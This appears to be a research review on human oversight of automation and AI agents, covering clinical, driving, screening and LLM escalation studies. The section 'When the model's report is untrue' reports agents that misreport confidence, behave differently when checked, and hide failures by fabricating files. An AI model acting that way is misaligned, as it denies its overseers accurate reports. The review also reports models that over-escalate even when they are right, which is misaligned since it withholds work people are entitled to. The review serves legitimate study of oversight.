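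Human-factors researchers call the wider pattern the lumberjack effect, because the taller a tree is, the harder it falls. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a higher degree of automation (DOA) improves performance and reduces workload while the system works, but worsens performance when it fails.

Three of these researchers had tested the idea in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They divided automation into four stages. In a hospital, for example, a system might call attention to abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, or give the treatment through an infusion pump. Automating a later stage, or more of the same stage, counts as a higher degree of automation.

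The table shows how each outcome changed as automation increased. A rank correlation of 1 means that the outcome always rose with the degree of automation, −1 means that it always fell, and 0 means no consistent pattern.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance in routine work | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Operators' own ratings of workload | 12 | −0.24 |
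| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

These figures measure how consistent the effects were, because the researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment by whether they differed significantly. A large effect therefore counts the same as a small one.

The trade-off was strongest in six experiments that compared support for analysis with support for choosing an action, where the correlation was about 0.7 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. The researchers suggest that choosing an action keeps people aware of the situation, much as people remember a word better if they come up with it themselves. They recommend keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever they may have to take over.

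The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. Judging by the results listed for each experiment, only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown. Both came from the same three researchers, two of whom also worked on the meta-analysis.

Selective automation moves from analysis to action in every case the system decides, whereas withholding leaves the final choice to a person. The meta-analysis therefore gives some reason to expect better oversight under withholding. But the operators in these experiments were watching the process when the automation failed, and they knew they had to take over. If software misreports a scan under selective automation, no one may be watching. Applying the result to a stream of separate cases is therefore an inference, and it is probably too optimistic for the cases the system decides.

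### Do professionals show the same pattern?

Fourteen of the 18 experiments tested students. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews' awareness of the situation improved as automation increased, contrary to the prediction. Workload did not fall as expected, and more automation did not make crews worse at handling failures.

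Wickens and colleagues raised five objections:

1. The part that failed was a valve in the plant. The computerized procedure system that supported the crews kept working.
2. The test of awareness asked which readings were important, not what the readings were at that moment.
3. Crews' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them further out of the loop.
4. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment could have missed a real effect.
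5. It had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance during failures.

In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each point and kept their conclusion. In another exchange, they argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so results from simple laboratory tasks may not predict what happens in a control room. *Impact of Automation*, by Balfe et al., also found benefits from automation in a complex control task. People reported less workload as automation increased, even during disruptions, and their performance varied least at the highest level of automation.

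The first objection matters most for AI that makes decisions, because a confident error is a failure of the automation itself, like a procedure system recommending the wrong step. The nuclear experiment suggests that good automation needn't weaken professionals' response to other faults, but it didn't test how they respond when the automation itself is wrong. Wickens and colleagues concede that their meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings.

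In a newer experiment, again with students, the automation itself failed. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, gave 204 students a simulated air traffic control task with 30 pairs of aircraft on course to pass too close together. For half the participants, the automation highlighted pairs that might conflict and left the decision to them. For the other half, it moved one aircraft to a new altitude by itself. Both versions missed the same six conflicts.

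Participants whose automation acted by itself took 12.1 seconds longer, on average, to fix the conflicts it missed than participants with less automation. But they fixed about the same share of these conflicts and intervened less often when there was no conflict. The delay is serious in air traffic control but may not be in a task with no deadline.

The researchers also asked participants about their workload and fatigue every three minutes. When a person's workload was one point above their own average on a ten-point scale, their odds of fixing a missed conflict were about 43% lower. Automation could therefore help people catch errors if it reduced their workload enough, even as it made them less involved. In this experiment, workload was only slightly lower with the more active system, and the difference was not statistically significant.

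### Warning drivers early or all at once

A driver who has been looking at a screen may have only seconds to take control when an automated car reaches its limits. The car can issue a sudden takeover request, or it can display its reliability continuously so that the driver sees any decline.

*Human Automation Coordination* (Hopkins, 2019) compared a takeover request with a reliability display in a driving simulator. Participants used adaptive cruise control and automatic steering while doing a word-matching task on a tablet. The takeover request appeared six seconds before the automation failed. The displayed reliability began to fall 26 seconds before the failure and crossed a warning threshold, accompanied by a sound, about six seconds before it. Some failures happened at intersections, where drivers had learned to expect them, and others had no visible cause.

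Both displays led to earlier and smoother takeovers than no display. At predictable failures, drivers with the reliability display took control 1.8 seconds sooner than those with the takeover request, and at unpredictable failures they did so 2.2 seconds sooner. At 50 miles per hour, a car travels about 45 meters in two seconds. But drivers put their hands on the wheel at about the same time with either display, and the reliability display gave steadier steering only at the intersections. Hopkins suggests that the drop in displayed reliability made drivers look up, which helped more when there was something to see.

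Earlier studies that Hopkins reviews support the same conclusion, although they compared a display of uncertainty with no display. Beller and colleagues (2013) showed drivers a symbol when the automation was uncertain. Drivers who had the symbol kept a longer time to collision with the car ahead when the automation failed, and they trusted the system more. Helldin and colleagues (2013) showed the car's confidence as seven bars, like the signal strength on a phone, and found that drivers who had this display took over faster.

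Hopkins's comparison favored the reliability display in two ways. The display gave drivers 20 seconds more notice, so an equally early takeover request might have worked just as well. The displayed reliability also fell before every failure and at no other time. Beller's symbol was more realistic in this respect because it sometimes appeared when nothing went wrong. A real car will also sometimes fail when its confidence is high, and a continuous display would then reassure the driver just before the failure. Similarly, people judging incomes became more likely to follow a model's confident errors when they saw its confidence.

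Slides hosted by NASA make a broader case for such displays, arguing that transparency can reduce the harm from automation failures while keeping automation's benefits. The driving results fit this argument when the system detects a problem, but they don't show that transparency helps when it fails to detect one.

*Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, 2026) develops time limits for taking over control that adapt to the driver and the situation. Drivers may also vary in how closely they watch the road before taking over. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some earlier studies found drivers looked away from the road much more when automation was on, but that the evidence as a whole was mixed.

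Unlike the driver of a failing car, a radiologist can usually take time over a deferred scan. The model's confidence on one scan also gives little warning about the next. The benefit of a gradual warning therefore doesn't carry over directly to withholding or to selective automation, though it may matter more for an AI agent that stops halfway through a task to ask for approval. The nearest equivalent in a hospital would be a running record of the model's recent performance, which would warn radiologists if it was getting worse. The driving studies did not test this.

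### Physicians and a failing AI

Even experienced physicians often fail to overrule wrong advice. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites a study in which experienced physicians accepted 33% to 48% of a system's incorrect advice on mammograms. In another, wrong advice on electrocardiograms made physicians far less accurate than they were alone.

Explanations do little to protect clinicians from a model's errors. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an earlier experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, in which a systematically biased model lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by more than 11 percentage points. When the model also explained its predictions, accuracy still fell by about nine points. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* reports that physicians could not effectively filter out inaccurate AI advice, and suggests research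 on better ways to communicate the AI's uncertainty.

Those experiments tested individual errors, but a randomized study published in *npj Digital Medicine* on November 13, 2026 tested whether physicians notice that a whole system is getting worse. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) reports that 48 physicians in this study classified heart sounds with an AI whose accuracy the researchers lowered from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then 0%.

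The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six of them (12.5%) said without prompting that the system had got worse, and 18 (37.5%) said so when the researchers asked directly. In the final block, physicians still did not reliably overrule the AI, even though the sound and the visual information did not match.

The physicians adjusted too little to changes in the AI's accuracy. At the start, the AI was right 90% of the time, and they would have done better by always copying it. At the end, all its advice was wrong, and they still got about 42% of the cases wrong.

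One group gave its own answer before seeing the AI's, a technique called cognitive forcing. This did not improve performance. In the final block, that group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The two groups had only 48 physicians between them, so the gap may be partly due to chance. Still, the result is a reason for caution about designs that rely on this safeguard, including human-aligned calibration, which needs the physician to record a view first. Physicians may form their own judgement and still not trust it when the AI disagrees.

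The study has other limits. It tested one skill in a laboratory, 38% of the physicians were still in training, and real systems seldom drop from 90% accuracy to 0%. Neely notes that the researchers call their results initial evidence, but doubts that a credit officer or a junior lawyer who approves an AI agent's work fifty times a day would do better than physicians who knew they were in an experiment.

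The physicians' answers showed the change in the AI more clearly than their comments did. If the AI was right 90% of the time and the physicians were right 81% of the time, they could have disagreed with it on at most 29% of cases. In the last block, every correct answer required disagreeing with the AI, so they disagreed with it on at least 58%. Few physicians said that anything had changed, but their rate of disagreement at least doubled, so a hospital that counted disagreements could have raised an alarm.

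That fits the researchers' recommendation that organizations look for patterns across thousands of decisions that no single reviewer could see. Full display and withholding automatically produce the necessary data on the confident cases, since a person answers each one while seeing the AI's prediction. Under selective automation, a hospital would have to send some of those cases to radiologists to get the data. This advantage of withholding is an inference from the heart-sound figures, and it would shrink if people followed a failing AI more closely than these physicians did.

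Neely suggests that organizations mix known errors into reviewers' work, measure how many the reviewers catch, and set thresholds at which the AI must defer. The known errors would also keep reviewers from concluding that the system is always right, although the heart-sound study did not test whether that makes them more alert.

### Losing the skill to step in

People can miss an error because they have lost the skill to recognize it. The first people to supervise an automated process usually learned by doing the work themselves, but their successors may never have done it.

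Colonoscopy is the best-known test case in medicine. AI can mark possible polyps on the screen while a physician examines the bowel, and Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* cites an analysis of 43 clinical trials in which physicians found more polyps with this help. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how physicians performed without it by comparing colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centers in the three months before the centers introduced it and the three months after.

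| Colonoscopies | Number | Share in which physicians found an adenoma (a polyp that can become cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before it arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after it arrived | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after it arrived | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% is consistent with a loss of skill or attention. Critics replied that the study was observational and that other things had changed too. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so physicians may have been more rushed, and the patients may have differed. The last row gives the critics some support, because physicians with AI found fewer adenomas than they had found alone a few months earlier, even though AI usually raises the detection rate. A heavier workload or healthier patients could explain the drop in both rows, but so could less careful searching.

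Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that takes years to build. Physicians may instead have got used to the AI pointing things out and searched less actively when it was off, a habit that could develop faster. The fact-checkers similarly spent less time on statements when the AI was confident, but the physicians' habit would have carried over to cases without AI.

If that explanation is right, withholding may protect skill less than it seems to. The Polish physicians still did nearly half their colonoscopies unaided, yet their detection rate without AI fell. But withholding has radiologists work alone on the hard cases, whereas in Poland the examination date determined whether physicians had AI. Nobody has established which kind of practice preserves skill better.

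The evidence is even more indirect for selective automation, because the physicians in the study examined every patient themselves. To check whether radiologists who receive only uncertain scans are losing their skill with ordinary ones, a hospital could regularly have them read a random set of ordinary scans without AI and compare their results with those from before it introduced the system.

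## Tests of whether language models know when to ask a person

A scan classifier gives a probability with each answer, but a language model produces text, so a designer has to choose what to count as its confidence. The choice matters most for agents, models that take actions such as editing files or running commands. An agent that misjudges its chances of success may act without escalating, which means stopping to ask a person first.

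### Where the confidence comes from

The most direct source of a confidence estimate is the model's token probabilities. A language model writes by giving a probability to every next token (a word or part of a word) and choosing among the likely ones. If a question has options A to D and the model gives the token "B" a probability of 70%, its confidence in B is 70%. For longer answers, software can average the logarithms of the token probabilities, but the result depends partly on phrasing, because many different sentences can express the same answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) adds that training a model to behave as people prefer can make its token probabilities less well calibrated.

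A second source is the model's stated percentage, which changes with the wording of the request and hardly varies in some models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models (3 to 9 billion parameters) state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. Their token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones much better than their stated confidence does.

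Third, software can ask a model the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. If four of five answers mean the same thing, the method assigns that answer 80% confidence. A model can repeat the same mistake all five times, so a wrong answer can still receive high confidence.

The fourth source is a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a question) as input. Researchers train the probe on questions the model got right or wrong. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that activations contain well-calibrated information about accuracy, but in a direction almost perpendicular to the one that carries the model's stated confidence. A model can therefore state 95% confidence while its activations indicate a likely error. Adjusting the activations so that the stated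 confidence matched the probe's estimate reduced the calibration error. Outsiders can rarely see the activations or token probabilities of commercial models.

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) compared 24 methods that need only the text a model produces. The table shows one of them, in which the model reasons, answers and then states its confidence. The calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between confidence and accuracy across ten bands of confidence.

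| Questions | Model | Right when asked once | Calibration error, asked once | Calibration error, five answers combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (several facts to combine) | GPT-5-mini | 62% | 11.8 | 2.9 |
| Hard (several facts to combine) | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56% | 31.8 | 8.6 |
| Easy (about a given passage) | GPT-5-mini | 96% | 1.0 | 10.8 |
| Easy (about a given passage) | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92% | 6.5 | 10.6 |

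Combining answers helped on hard questions but hurt on easy ones, where an occasional stray answer lowered the confidence below the model's true accuracy. It also raised the average chance that a right answer scored higher than a wrong one, from 72% to 81% across four models and three sets of questions.

Some larger models do well when they state their uncertainty as a single number. In the tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a mean squared error of 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones of the same generation. But newer models weren't always better, and the worst score, 0.367, came from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the most recent models tested.

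### The choice to act or escalate

An agent needs a good estimate of its uncertainty, and it must also decide how sure it has to be to act without asking a person. In *Act or Escalate?*, DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested how eight models make that decision. They built four sets of cases from records of what people had done: whether hotel guests kept their bookings, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a person rated higher. A fifth set, used as a side check, contained moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, and models escalated at least 68% of those.

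Each case took two turns. In the first, the model received the case and a hint about how predictable such cases are, for example that the lender approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. It then made a prediction. In the second, the model received its prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person. In the basic version, the instructions didn't mention the downside of making an error or of escalating.

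Every model escalated less when the hint implied higher accuracy, but they differed greatly in how much accuracy they required before they mostly stopped escalating. The researchers fitted a line to each model's escalation rates and found the accuracy at which the rate crossed 50%. The last column of the table shows, by Chow's rule, how bad a wrong answer would have to be relative to an escalation to justify that switching point.

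| Model | Accuracy at which it switched to acting | Cost of an error that would justify this, if asking costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Above 100% | – |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% | – |

A figure above 100% means that the fitted line never fell to 50%, so the model would escalate most cases even if its predictions were always right. Size and model family did not predict the switching point. A company that replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano to save money would also get a far more cautious agent, even if it kept the same instructions.

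The researchers then removed the hint, so a model's escalation rate depended on its own estimate of its accuracy. They inferred this estimate by finding the hinted accuracy that had produced the same escalation rate. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 pairings of a model with a type of case (66%). GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an inferred estimate of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%, but its inferred estimate was up to 38 points too low on some loan cases and up to 27 points too high on some comments. This indirect method assumes that a model uses its own estimate in the same way as a hinted one. Several models' escalation rates also didn't fall steadily as hinted accuracy rose, which makes the matching less reliable.

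Overconfidence was separate from the tendency to act without asking a person. Mixtral 8x7B greatly overestimated its accuracy but still escalated most cases to a person. Correcting a model's confidence therefore doesn't ensure that it asks at the right times.

### Teaching a model the cost of an error

DiSorbo and Ju also told models that acting on a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, so a model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75% and act otherwise. They scored each choice against this rule, using the hinted accuracy as the chance of being right.

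| Instructions | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Telling Qwen3.5-9B the costs helped little unless it also reasoned, because a model has to work through what the costs imply to use them. Reasoning without stated costs also helped little, and it made the model act more often. The results with reasoning come from samples of 50 cases, compared with 250 for the others.

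Fine-tuning worked better still. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of reading the accuracy from the hint, multiplying the error rate by the cost of an error and comparing the result with the cost of asking. The trained model chose correctly in 98% to 100% of cases, including on film ratings, which weren't in its training data.

Without the hint, the model's accuracy fell to about 84%. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but used an accuracy figure it had made up, usually between 75% and 85%. The exact figure mattered when an error was penalized four times as heavily as asking, and there the model chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. Fine-tuning had taught it to apply a rule to a number it was given, but nobody can provide that number in most real work.

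The study also defines the right answer as whatever the person chose. If the lender had turned down a creditworthy applicant, a model that predicted approval was counted as wrong. Escalating always led to the right answer for a fixed penalty, as in Chow's original rule. The results therefore show how well models predict when they will disagree with people, but not when asking a person leads to a better decision.

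### Declining to answer

Abstention benchmarks test the simpler skill of recognizing questions that a model can't or shouldn't answer. *AbstentionBench* (2025) combines 20 datasets of such questions, including math problems with a missing premise and questions about events after the model's training. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) explains that the benchmark also includes answerable questions, so a model can't score well by always abstaining.

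*AbstentionBench* found that larger models were no better at abstaining, and that training models to reason made them more accurate but worse at abstaining. Part of the problem may be that models don't express what they detect. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution but often don't say so.

Frontier models have improved a great deal since then. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) asks 6,000 factual questions and subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, with no penalty for abstaining. In November 2025, the best model scored 4.8 and only three scored above zero. Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54 on *v1.1*, which Artificial Analysis released in October 2026. This version dropped questions that had become too easy, so comparing the two scores understates the progress.

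Models near the top of the ranking reach similar scores in very different ways. Claude Fable 5.1 answers the most questions correctly, 68%, and its net score of 46 implies that it gets about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's published figures imply about 59% right and only 5% wrong. If a person took over every question the model did not fully answer, Fable 5.1 would hand over about 10 of every 100 questions and leave about 22 errors unreviewed, while Gemini 4 Carbon would hand over about 37 and leave about 5.

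The scoring rule also makes a wrong answer cancel one right answer, so a model gains on average by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure. The model with the highest score may therefore not be the best one for a hospital that needs a threshold of 75%.

### Asking in the middle of a task

An agent often can't tell at the start what it will need to ask. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 programming and database tasks and made three to five essential details in each missing, vague or contradictory. A database task might ask for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent could ask a simulated colleague questions, but got a useful answer only if the question was about one of the altered details.

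The table covers the database tasks. An agent solved a task if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it resolved by asking | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |

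Every model solved fewer than 10% of the programming tasks that required asking questions. The two GPT models usually assumed an answer instead of asking, while Gemini asked more questions, but often not about what it needed to know. After a smaller model was trained with rewards for asking relevant questions that covered the missing information, it asked better questions and solved more tasks, including in the domain it had not been trained on.

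These results date from April 2026, and newer models do much better. In the latest ranking by Scale Labs, which runs the benchmark, Muse Wonder 1.0 scores 79.7 and GPT-6 Astra scores 65.3. Both scores are higher than those of any model in the April results on either of the benchmark's main measures, task success and quality of questions.

Even a good question may not help if an agent asks it too late. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, withheld a detail from an agent's instructions and supplied it at a chosen point in the task. When the detail concerned the goal, agents succeeded 78% of the time if they got it 10% of the way through, 50% if they got it at 30%, and 39% at 70%, compared with 40% if they never got it. Details about which data to use stayed useful until about halfway. When the models could decide for themselves whether to ask, GPT-5.2 asked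 in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The first question typically came 43% of the way through for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Theory also favors asking early, because an agent that stops early saves the rest of its work. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) studies a small model that can hand a task to a stronger one partway through. If the only alternative is to finish alone, the small model should hand over when its chance of being right is below a threshold. That threshold is the one from learning to defer plus the cost of the remaining work divided by the cost of an error. If the stronger model is right 95% of the time and asking costs a quarter as much as an error, the learning-to-defer threshold is 70%. Remaining work that costs a tenth as much as an error raises the threshold to 80% at the start, and it falls back to 70% by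 the end. Waiting also has some value, because further work shows the agent whether it is on track. In the HiL-Bench database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database but only 11% from the instructions alone. Asking about the goal early and about details later would fit both findings.

The newest models still ask many pointless questions. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), where agents operate a computer for simulated users, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23% of runs on information tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%, while no other model exceeded 5%. The models asked 609 questions in total. Only 24% were about something the user had left out, and 53% were about something the user had already stated.

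### Requests that people approve without reading

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses company logs to examine how often agents stop in ordinary use. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stops by itself, the most common reason is to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while only 11% of stops are to get approval for an action. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

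In the same logs, new users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had used it for 750 sessions. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have learned to watch for trouble, or people who stay with the product that long may have differed from the start.

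Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests to run a command. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. The article also describes a better test, in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do programming work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

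The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. The comparison also counts only dangerous commands and leaves out how often each side would block a safe one, and the company was testing its own product. These limitations don't easily explain so large a gap, though. Adding the human reviewers to the automatic check would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because they caught just six that it missed. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that constant approval requests don't produce safe behavior but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through.

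Fatigue explains only part of the testers' failure. They rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, so they missed most of them even when fresh. Many requests are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched to approving everything automatically. In 31, the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" doesn't show what the script will do.

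### How agent design wears down oversight

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that these failures follow from how companies build agents. An agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can review them, and asks the user to approve one step after another. According to the paper, people respond by approving quickly, and as they do less of the work themselves, they lose the awareness and skill they would need to catch an error.

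If a company treats approvals as a sign of success when training its next model, a tired user's quick approval counts as evidence that the output was good. Over time, training could favor confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make users even less careful.

The first part is fairly well supported, since it matches the testers' results and older research on automation. The training loop is a hypothesis, and Mitchell and colleagues present it as one. The rise in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users also suggests that some people adapt. Mitchell and colleagues reply to this objection that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas with an agent the person has to authorize actions while tracking a plan with many steps. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up.

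They suggest making requests for approval fewer and more meaningful. An organization could set limits within which an agent needs no approval, have it finish a unit of work before presenting all the changes together, and require explicit checks only before consequential actions. They also suggest that users record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, although a similar step did not help the physicians in the heart-sound study.

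Asking a person to review fewer actions can be safer. In an invented example, an agent takes 100 actions, five of them harmful. If all 100 go to a reviewer, the reviewer tires and catches one of the harmful ones. If only 12 go to the reviewer, including four of the harmful ones, the reviewer stays alert and catches three. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer whose attention declines and also finds that, beyond some point, escalating more actions makes the system less safe. The model was not tested on people, so it is unknown where that point lies in practice.

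What people are asked to approve may matter as much as how often they are asked. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual commands. These rejections show that people read the plans, though some are surely matters of taste. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that major agent platforms are already moving beyond simple approve-or-reject requests, for example by letting people edit a proposed action before it runs.

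### When the model's report is untrue

When an agent asks a person less often, the method for deciding when to ask matters more. If that method relies on the agent's own report of its confidence, it works only if the report is truthful. Recalibration can correct overconfidence that an agent reports honestly, but it fails if the agent reports high confidence to finish a task, or reports differently when it expects a check. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid failures by fabricating files or substituting other sources for ones they could not reach.

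A separate check on the action itself, like Anthropic's, doesn't depend on the agent's account, though it has errors of its own. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend comparing an agent's summaries with the raw log of its actions, and occasionally giving it an impossible task, such as summarizing a deleted file, to see whether it reports the failure.

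## Deployed systems and the law on human oversight

Breast screening offers the best evidence on systems in everyday use, because programmes screen hundreds of thousands of women and later learn which cancers they missed. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. Two large studies, MASAI in Sweden and PRAIM in Germany, added software to those readings, and in both, at least one radiologist still looked at every mammogram.

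### MASAI: a score that sets the number of readers

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, which determined how many radiologists read it (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*). One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The readers always saw the score. For scores of 8 to 10, they read the images first with only the score and then again with marks on the suspicious areas.

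The table covers the first 39,996 women in the AI group, except for 306 whose images the software could not score.

| Risk score | Readers | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The next table gives results for all the women. The first two rows come from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, and the others from Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening.

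| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI support, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* also reported "fewer missed cancer cases", based on 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers set out to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they did.

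Screening with AI also found 76 more cancers than standard screening, but only 11 fewer appeared in the next two years. Some of the other additional cancers may be ones that standard screening would have caught at a later round, and some may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have harmed the woman. Two years of follow-up isn't enough to tell these apart.

### PRAIM: normal tags and a safety net

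The software in the German study came close to withholding its uncertain predictions. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analyzed data from 461,818 women at 12 sites, 260,739 of them in the AI group. The software tagged 59% of the AI group's examinations as "normal" in the radiologists' worklist and rated 1.5% as highly suspicious. It showed no prediction for the remaining 39% or so, where its confidence was lower.

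Radiologists read the examinations rated highly suspicious without seeing that rating. If a radiologist judged one of them unsuspicious, a warning called the safety net appeared and marked the suspicious area. The radiologist could then change the decision or keep it. The warning appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists accepted it 1,077 times, which led to 541 recalls for further tests and 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected it 1,156 times, and the paper does not report how many of those women had cancer, leaving that to a later follow-up.

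Two radiologists read every scan, including the ones tagged normal. For 152,970 women, only one of the two used the AI viewer. Radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the comparison group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were about the same.

Radiologists in PRAIM chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer, so the trial was not randomized. Some read the scans tagged normal in the viewer and then went back to their usual software for the rest, which left the comparison group with a larger share of suspicious scans. The researchers, some of whom worked for Vara, the company that makes the software, had to change their analysis plan to adjust for this. They have left the analysis of interval cancers for the follow-up.

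Eisemann and colleagues then calculated what would have happened under selective automation, with nobody reading the scans tagged normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, recalls would have fallen by 15%, and radiologists would have had 57% fewer scans to read. But selective automation would have missed 20 cancers that radiologists found on scans tagged normal. Finding those 20 took 1,905 recalls, or about 95 for each cancer, compared with fewer than three for each cancer found through the safety net. As in the earlier simulations on recorded mammograms, the researchers assumed that radiologists would read the remaining scans as they did before.

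### What the outcomes leave unknown about the readers

MASAI shows that the whole procedure was safe by the trial's chosen measure. It doesn't show what the radiologists' judgement contributed, because no group of readers worked with the score hidden. Radiologists could have produced similar totals whether they mostly deferred to the score or weighed it carefully.

Lång and colleagues hoped that the score would sway radiologists. They expected those who knew a scan was low-risk to raise fewer false alarms, and those who knew it was high-risk to miss less. They saw no sign of harm from this, since the false-positive rate did not rise, but they warn that readers could come to rely too much on the software as they get used to it.

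PRAIM provides a rough check on whether a "normal" tag makes readers careless, because the software rated scans in both groups but only radiologists using the AI viewer could see the tag.

| Scans the software rated normal | AI group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Women recalled, per 1,000 | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| Cancers found, per 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

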